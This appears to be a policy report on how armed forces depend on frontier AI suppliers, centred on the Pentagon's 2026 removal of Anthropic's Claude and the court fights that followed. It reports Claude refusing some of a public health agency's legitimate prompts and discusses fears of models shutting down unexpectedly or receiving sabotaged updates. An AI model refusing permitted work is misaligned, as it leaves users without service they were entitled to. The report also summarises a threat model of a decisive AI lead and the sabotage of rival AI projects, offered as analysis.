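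Frontier firms can now match much of this. Their models do mathematics that used to need scarce specialists, and the firms can run many copies at once on chips they already own or rent. Codebreaking also suits the way developers train models, because a computer can check whether an attack recovered the key and the developer can reinforce whatever worked. A model that improves at mathematics and programming is likely to improve at codebreaking too, even if its developer is not aiming for that. Anthropic and OpenAI came across the weaknesses while testing their new models' abilities.

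The firms lack the means to turn a mathematical weakness into intelligence. A signals agency intercepts foreign messages, has the legal authority to read them and employs people who understand what they mean. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. He also says that the agency already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A frontier firm's discovery may therefore give its home state a military advantage even if the firm has no military contract.

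### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Much of the public evidence on targeting concerns software narrower than a frontier model. One of the largest reported gains comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used the Maven Smart System, a platform that helps soldiers find and track possible targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people roughly matched the efficiency of one that had employed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The corps achieved this over several years of exercises in which soldiers and engineers changed the software and the procedures together. The comparison is between an exercise and a real war, so it probably exaggerates the saving.

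In 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. Israeli intelligence officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, that an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers are right, better software could have reduced the errors, but commanders decided how long officers spent on each name.

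Language models help with the reading that comes before such decisions. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military used commercial AI to transcribe, translate and search intercepted messages. One officer described a machine translation that confused an Arabic term for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment". The person checking it missed the error at first, and the officer caught it by chance. In February 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear what the model contributed.

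No public test seems to have compared how analysts do the same work with the best model and with one six months older. Until one does, nobody outside government can put a figure on what a frontier lead adds to intelligence work.

### The argument that a lead could be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a large enough lead in AI could give one state power over all the others. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a developer with AI that can do AI research could run thousands of copies of it at far more than human speed, and perhaps fit a decade of progress into a year. This might produce superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its owner might then develop weapons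 or defences that rivals could not counter, such as a way to find the submarines that carry their nuclear missiles.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals would see the danger of a decisive lead and sabotage the leader's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a decisive lead is possible, but a state that openly pursues one invites attack.

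Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American think tank, are more cautious in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They list the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a devastating cyber first strike, as one possibility. But they also point out that breakthroughs have rarely produced such weapons, with nuclear bombs the great exception, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology has usually mattered more than being first to invent it.

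The events of 2026 support parts of the argument. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is far less than a decade of progress in a year, but even a doubling matters if rivals do not match it. A firm that works at twice a rival's pace for a year gains the equivalent of twelve months of the rival's progress. Zero Energy is evidence that one generation of models can turn an impossible task into a routine one.

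The cryptography case suggests that a lead in AI could give a military a large advantage, but one that may not last. Reading an enemy's secret messages is about as close to a decisive advantage as anything in the public record. But two firms independently found weaknesses within months of each other, and a third reported progress on the same mathematics. If several laboratories make a discovery at nearly the same time, none of them has it to itself for long, and a Chinese laboratory a few months behind may make it too.

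### The argument that adoption matters more

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) finds that in three industrial revolutions, the advantage went to the country that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much other science, but the United States trained more ordinary engineers and put machine tools into far more factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American companies used computers more widely. The winners had what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools and professional bodies that train large numbers of people to use a new technology.

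Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the organisation has to change. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the early 1940s the American and Japanese navies had learned to use carriers in groups as their main striking force. With a closed AI model, the firm and its investors pay to build it and a military can rent it fairly cheaply, but the military still has to reorganise its own staff work, data and training.

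Some cyber evidence fits this view. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC judged that in the near term only highly capable states with the money, training data and expertise would be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced cyber operations. Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, even though both can buy much the same models. An attacker loses little if its AI crashes a victim's server, but a hospital may have to cancel surgery if its own defensive AI crashes one.

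RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which 157 participants attempted the same kinds of hacking challenge, half of them with access to AI tools. It reports "limited evidence of uplift". The trial ended in January 2026 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind the frontier, so the result may not hold for current models.

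A more basic problem for both scholars is that their historical cases involve tools that people had to learn to use. A machine tool needs a machinist, and an aircraft carrier needs thousands of trained sailors. GPT-6.2 Astra, by contrast, broke into Zero Energy by itself. If AI can do a whole job, a military may need far less training and reorganisation to benefit from it, and the quality of the model would matter more. Which of them is right therefore depends largely on how much of an organisation's work AI can take over. So far it can take over much more in hacking and codebreaking than in an infantry brigade, which has to move fuel, repair vehicles and follow orders under fire.

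### What evidence would separate the two

Some arithmetic helps to show where each theory is likely to hold. Call the follower's delay in getting an equally good model *L*, and call the time that each side needs to put it into service *A*. The leader then has the capability in use alone for

*W* = *L* + *A*(follower) − *A*(leader).

Mozilla estimated that the best American models were roughly four months ahead of China's open ones. With a four-month lead, if the leader's army needs eighteen months to bring a new capability into service and the follower's needs twelve, then *W* = 4 + 12 − 18 = −2, and the follower has it in use two months earlier. If both sides' codebreakers can use a new result within a month, the leader keeps all four months. These adoption times are illustrative, but a frontier lead is likely to matter most where a capability can be put into service quickly and does irreversible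 damage.

Better evidence would come from varying the model and the organisation separately.

| Observation | If the frontier lead matters more | If adoption matters more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One unit does the same task with two generations of model | Results differ greatly | Results differ little |
| Two units with different training use the same model | Results differ little | Results differ greatly |
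| A rival obtains an equally good model | The leader's advantage soon disappears | The advantage lasts while the rival reorganises |
| States respond to a rival's AI project | They threaten or sabotage it | They compete in training, data and procurement |

AISI has in effect made the first comparison for hacking, with the model working alone, and the results differed greatly. RAND's trial compared people with and without AI, but not newer models with older ones. An army could make the first two comparisons in an ordinary exercise by giving two staffs the same intelligence problem and switching their models halfway through. Some armies may already have done this and classified the results. Sabotage is harder to interpret, because states that carry it out rarely admit it and would hack AI laboratories for commercial secrets anyway.

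The two theories imply different priorities for a dependent state. If the frontier lead matters more, the state needs the newest model, including abilities that the firm reserves for trusted customers, and even a few months' delay is dangerous. If adoption matters more, an older model may be enough, but the state has to be sure of keeping access to it, because its forces will have spent years learning to work with it.

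## How armed forces come to rely on a supplier's model

An armed force can end a contract for an AI model in a day, but replacing the model takes longer because by then it runs on secure networks, works inside other software and has users who have learned how it behaves. The United States is the best-documented case. Its armed forces adopted Claude early, came to use it widely and then had to remove it in 2026, which gives some evidence of how hard each step is to undo.

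### From the contract to the classified network

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Together the contracts could cost at most $800 million, well under one per cent of the department's planned research and development spending that year. Contracts of this size do little to tie the buyer to a supplier. When the department declared a ban on Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, OpenAI within hours announced a deal for the same classified networks.

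Soldiers can't send secret files to a firm's ordinary servers, so the next step is to run a copy of the model in a data centre that the government has cleared for such material. The US Department of Defense grades these environments by "Impact Level". Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 is for more sensitive material.

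Claude reached the classified networks in late 2024, months before the July contracts, because Palantir, which already had secure systems there, hosted it. In early 2026 Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to be running on those networks. The department therefore had contracts with four suppliers, but none of the other three provided a working substitute on the networks where it relied on Claude most.

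Few companies run clouds that the government has cleared for secret work, and software written for one cloud may not run on another. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a custom US Navy cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it.

Security approval usually takes longer than installation. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another was simple. But reviewers have to approve the new model before it touches a classified system, and Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, says that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months". Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to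 18 months. These delays protect the supplier whose model is already in use, because a competitor with a better model may have to wait a year before a classified user can try it.

### GenAI.mil

Most military staff use AI for unclassified office work, and the department opened a separate portal for them, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. It started with Google's Gemini. Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026). Chatham House also lists Claude among the portal's models, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply the new network.

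The War Department says its GenAI.mil portal is open to about three million people and that more than 1.3 million had used it within five months. Most of them may not depend much on any one model, because someone who types questions into a chat window can switch to a different one the next day. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, which would let other software call the model, and that it could not work inside an email inbox. The official also said it was impossible to build agents on it, but the department had counted hundreds of thousands of agents by May, so access to that feature may vary.

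The same official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and the official complained more about missing connections than about the quality of the models. Adding those connections would close the gap, but it would also make the portal's models harder to replace.

### Maven, and what users build around a model

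The Maven Smart System has many more of these connections. It combines data from military sensors, commercial data brokers and the open web, and helps staff turn the data into targets and plans. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 with Google as its main industrial partner. Google withdrew a year later after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Toh and Mullins point out that taxpayers funded the system's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion, several times the ceiling on Anthropic's contract.

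Claude had a limited role in Maven. It mainly sifted intelligence reports, found patterns in them and summarised the results, according to a source familiar with the work cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Kahn describes it as a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection that would let it fire a weapon, so removing it did not require rewiring any weapons.

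The Pentagon could buy a new model, but its staff and contractors had to redo a good deal of smaller work built around the old one. Palantir's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of Maven's prompts and workflows. A prompt is the standing instruction that tells a model how to handle a task. People usually refine it by trial and error until one model responds well, so the same words may get a worse answer from another model. Military developers had also built their own agents to search large amounts of data, and they expected to lose these agents in a switch.

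Staff also learn where a model tends to go wrong, so those who used Claude most skilfully have the most to relearn when it is replaced. Kahn, who studies automation bias (people's tendency to trust machines too much), worries that users will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

An armed force may also lose the ability to do the work without AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, the work fell from 4,000 hours to four. Sankar's company sells the system, so his figures deserve caution, but even a much smaller saving would tempt a headquarters to reassign most of its planners. After a few years, it might be unable to return to the old method if the software failed.

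### Taking Claude out

On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the armed forces and their contractors would stop using Anthropic's products, after the firm refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump told most federal agencies to stop at once but gave the Pentagon six months, because the technology was already part of military platforms, as PBS reported. An official had earlier told Axios that any break would need "an orderly replacement" and conceded that rival models were slightly behind for government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

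The deadline moved twice, according to memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, signed both department-wide memos.

| Order | Date in 2026 | Deadline for removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hegseth's announcement | 27 February | 27 August |
| Davies' first memo, allowing 180 days | 6 March | 2 September |
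| Davies' second memo, allowing 180 days again | 2 April | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its contractors | 9 July | 1 September |

Davies' first memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. It allowed exceptions beyond the deadline only for critical national security work "where no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). US forces were then using Claude in the war with Iran. In mid-March, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to a replacement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

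Some users resisted giving up Claude. Officials and contractors told Air Force Times that it was better than the alternatives, and one contractor said that Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. Some staff who had used Claude to query large datasets were doing the job by hand in Microsoft Excel. Other users delayed doing so because they expected the two sides to settle. Contractors had to decide whether to move fully to another supplier or to remove Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly.

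The armed services moved at different speeds. By 20 March the Marine Corps had said that it would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems.

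Contractors often didn't know where they were using Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and a program might send requests to Claude without its user knowing. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors until 1 August just to find and report every use. An armed force that wants to know how dependent it is on a supplier would have to do the same search, and few are likely to have done it without a crisis.

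On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move of classified AI workloads off Anthropic's models was about 90 per cent complete and that Maven had changed over "months ago". He expected to finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Later that month, a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting of the company (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*), which removed one reason to delay the move. On 11 October, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* that the department was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models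 such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

### How much the switch cost

If the department met its last deadline, the removal took about seven months, a month longer than Hegseth first allowed. Removal from Maven, which seemed the hardest system to change, took less time. Saunders' estimate of 12 to 18 months was therefore too high, at least for a department whose leaders were determined to hurry. The rival models also had a head start, since court filings made public in June show that a government version of Grok had worked in Maven during the Iran war.

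Seven months is only a rough measure of the technical difficulty. Some of that time went on writing orders and waiting for a settlement, so engineers working without interruption might have finished sooner. But Michael did not explain what the 90 per cent referred to. If he meant 90 per cent of systems, the remaining tenth could have included the hardest.

Nobody involved was neutral. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and wanted the break to look painless. Sankar's company did much of the conversion, and Saunders' firm does business with the government. The users who complained in March liked the tool they were losing. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But a newer model from one company will often beat an older model from another, so his comparison is weak evidence of what users would have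 had if Claude had stayed and Anthropic had kept updating it.

Toh and Mullins wrote at the end of October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The reports of difficulty they cite date from March, when the replacement work had barely begun, so those reports don't contradict Michael's or Sankar's later accounts. Toh and Mullins's doubt is still reasonable, because the later accounts did not include money spent, hours lost or error rates before and after the switch. "No operational impact" could be true of air strikes even if thousands of analysts were working more slowly.

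The department also had nearly ideal conditions for switching. Claude kept running while the department looked for a replacement, even during a war. The department chose when to leave, and three other American firms with strong models wanted its business. A military whose supplier cut it off without warning would have to switch after losing the service, and a smaller country might have trouble getting the suppliers' engineers to help.

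### Several suppliers, one platform

Michael said that being "solely reliant on one model" would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The department had already begun to spread its business among more suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put their AI on its classified networks, and it promised a design that "prevents AI vendor lock". Sankar said in an interview that Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

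The main benefit of approving and testing several models in advance is that the slowest steps are complete before a crisis begins. If three models have security approval and engineers have tested each on the same tasks, losing one means a few weeks of adjustment instead of a year of reviews. The buyer can also negotiate better prices and terms, because each supplier knows that the others could replace it.

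The eight suppliers cannot all substitute for one another. Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, make models at or near the frontier. Nvidia and Reflection offer open-weight models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the clouds that other companies' models run on. To keep models interchangeable, developers have to avoid features that only one model has, test every workflow with several models and teach users the typical mistakes of more than one.

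Some arithmetic shows the limits of adding suppliers. Suppose each model supplier has a chance *p* of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the platform they all run on has a chance *s*. If *n* suppliers fail independently of one another, the chance of losing the whole service is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*.

If *p* is 10 per cent and *s* is 2 per cent, the risk is 11.8 per cent with one supplier, 2.1 per cent with three and 2.0 per cent with eight. Going from three to eight barely helps because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared platform. These percentages are invented. Real suppliers would not fail independently, because they rent from the same clouds, buy many of the same chips and answer to the same government, so adding suppliers would help even less than the formula implies.

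Palantir owns Maven's shared platform. Sankar said the company was "stuck in the middle" of the dispute over Claude, but it came out in a stronger position. Users now choose between models in Palantir's software, and Sankar says the ability to switch has been driving the company's commercial growth. The easier the models are to replace, the more a customer's data, workflows and training are tied to the integrator rather than the model's supplier. The removal of Claude does not show how long it would take to remove Palantir.

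### NATO's version of Maven

Allies are buying the same platform. In April 2025, NATO announced that it had bought a version called MSS NATO for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from requirement to contract, among the fastest in NATO's history, and the headquarters planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO said the system used large language models but did not name their developers.

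By adopting Maven, NATO gained speed and a system much like the one the United States uses, which should make it easier to share information with American headquarters. It also took on the same kinds of difficulty in switching models as the Pentagon, with less power to manage them. When the Pentagon wanted to remove Claude, it could order its contractors to search their software, set a deadline and offer rival firms large contracts. NATO is a much smaller customer, with 32 governments to satisfy, and its contract is with Palantir rather than the makers of the models. If Palantir replaces a model to suit Washington, NATO's staff may have to adapt to one they did not choose. If NATO left Maven altogether, it would also lose the easy connection with American forces that made the system attractive.

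### Buying commercially or rebuilding public capacity

Doug Matty, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, defended the 2025 contracts by saying that commercial products would speed up military use of advanced AI. The Pentagon had already signed an estimated $53 billion in contracts with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022, according to a figure cited by Chatham House, which also describes a long shift from government laboratories towards commercial firms as the main source of new military technology.

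The economics of frontier models strengthen Matty's case. The cost of staying at the frontier at least doubles each year, and private investors and customers pay most of it. A ministry that trained its own model would have to find that money every year or fall behind, and it would be its own only supplier. The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because other firms had spent billions of dollars competing with Anthropic.

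Toh and Mullins argue that the US government has trusted commercial competition before and been disappointed. In the Second World War, officials dictated the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government handed industry more and more of the development of military technology and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain it. After the Cold War, defence firms merged into a few dominant ones, and costs did not fall as promised. Toh and Mullins see AI as the latest and perhaps most serious case, because a military that rents its models can do little to inspect what guides its decisions about whom to strike.

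They want the government to keep buying commercial technology but rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI systems, above all the data systems that models learn from and analyse. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first. Their proposal is more practical than building a national frontier model, because software that stores and connects military data costs far less than training a rival to Claude and does not go out of date every few months. It also addresses the part of the dependence that would remain even with more model suppliers.

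The difficulty is that the Pentagon would need engineers whom Palantir and the AI firms can pay more, and its staff would have to switch from a working system while using it in operations. A cheaper first step would be to own the data formats, prompts and test results, and require any integrator to hand them over in a form a competitor can use. The department would still rent its models and perhaps Maven, but it could replace Palantir without first relearning how its own staff work.

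## Who sets the limits on military use, the firm or its government

The Pentagon removed Claude from its networks in 2026 because Anthropic would sell it only with two limits on military use. American law does not clearly give either side final authority over such limits. A company may set terms for what it sells, and the government may buy from someone else, but each can also pressure the other in different ways.

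### How a firm can limit its own government

Usage policies are hard to enforce. Anthropic gave the US armed forces looser rules than it gave the public. They could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, described these rules as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a violation, and it had no technical means of stopping one.

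A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. Refusals work even inside a classified network, where nobody from the firm is watching, but they are imprecise. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov.

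At a court hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas asked why Anthropic couldn't build its limit on autonomous warfare into the model. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that this was not currently possible, Courthouse News reports. One difficulty is that a model asked to find vehicles in an image receives the same request whether a person will check the answer or a drone will act on it immediately.

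A firm has more control when it hosts the model itself. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic couldn't read. Lin found, on evidence the government did not rebut, that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it had delivered it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The US military was therefore less exposed to a sudden cut-off than an ordinary customer.

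The firm's remaining option is not to sell. Google chose this in 2018 when it left Project Maven, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A refusal to sell hurts the military most when it wants the firm's next model and no rival has one as good.

### What the government can do in return

A government that objects to a firm's limits on military use ordinarily cancels the contract. Anthropic's was worth up to $200 million over two years. Lin and the lawyers on both sides agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

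A supply-chain-risk designation is much more damaging. It excludes a company from sensitive military systems, as a direct supplier or a subcontractor, without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Congress created the power in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack. Anthropic estimated that the designation and the wider restrictions announced with it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the most it could earn from the contract in a year.

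The US government could also try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the president to make companies accept defence orders and fill them first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain Claude without restrictions but did not do so, so no court has decided whether the act allows this. An order to deliver an existing model without two contract clauses would require fairly little of a company, much less than making its engineers train a model not to refuse.

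An executive order of 2 June 2026 covers an earlier stage, when the government reviews frontier models before their release. An executive order directs federal agencies, and the president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to bind a private company. Even without a legal duty, firms have reasons to cooperate, because the government buys their products and controls their exports. The NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research relied on a similar relationship. Review also affects firms that sell nothing to the military. It can show officials what a model can do before anyone else can buy it, but it doesn't entitle the armed forces to use the model.

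### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

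Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. On surveillance, he argued that AI had made practices possible that existing law was not written to address. American agencies can, for example, buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it far easier to combine millions of such records into profiles. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. That objection could weaken as models improve.

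Both limits went further than the law. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but a defence secretary can rewrite it. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it wanted neither of the uses the firm had refused, according to Fox News. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who could forbid these uses than about what the armed forces would do.

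Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act. Lin later pointed out that these threats were hard to reconcile, since using the act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

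Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate the company. He also barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including work unrelated to defence. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the Pentagon's six-month phase-out.

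Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic, gave the official reasons afterwards in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that the company wanted a veto over operations, had become hostile in the press and might disable or alter Claude during a war. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

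Two incidents led to the memo. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He also said an Anthropic executive, speaking to a contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

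### Two laws and two court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The 2010 law, section 3252 of the military code, allows an ordinary challenge in a federal district court, which Anthropic filed in San Francisco. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 must be filed directly in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

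| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, from 2010 | Section 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Other orders at issue | Trump's ban across government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
| Early decision | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Refusal to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
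| Next stage | Appeal to the Ninth Circuit | Request for a rehearing by the full court, 13 October |

Lin's injunction of 26 March suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. It did not affect the designation under the other law or require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the remaining designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against court control over military AI supplies during a war, and agreed only to speed up the case.

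Together, the two decisions barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that military contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The government's lawyers had already described the section 3252 designation as much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports their assurance that the designation would not even stop a contractor from using a general licence for Claude to write software for a military system. The Pentagon could still forbid that by other means.

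On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. Lin also held that section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who might secretly sabotage a system, and that an open dispute over contract terms does not show that Anthropic is one. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely and argued instead that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Lin saw no reason to suspect this and noted that the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

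A week later, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement did not defy Lin, because the designation under the 2018 law remained in force and she had no power to remove it.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make important operations fail, Reuters reported. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

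Different wording explains part of the split. The 2018 law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and covers anyone who might "manipulate" or sabotage a product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described different threats. But wording cannot explain the disagreement over free speech, where the courts drew opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

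Katsas' concern about shutdowns seems to conflict with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach a delivered model, unless the danger comes from the model itself. As the public health agency found, a model may refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company being involved. That is a real reliability problem, but the Pentagon could test for it and any supplier's model might have it, so it is a weaker reason for singling out Anthropic.

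Neither ruling cancels the other. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from San Francisco, so its decision did not revive the orders that Lin struck down. Those appeals go to the Ninth Circuit, which had paused the government's challenge to the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Supreme Court could settle the conflict. In late November, the full D.C. Circuit had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

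### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI has said publicly that its classified agreement allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on rules that the government can change. If a future secretary relaxed the Pentagon's directive, OpenAI's limit could loosen too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. However, OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep its own safety software running and have security-cleared employees involved. It may therefore have weaker contractual limits than Anthropic wanted but more technical control than Anthropic had. In a leaked staff memo,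 Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he was not impartial, since OpenAI had just replaced his company.

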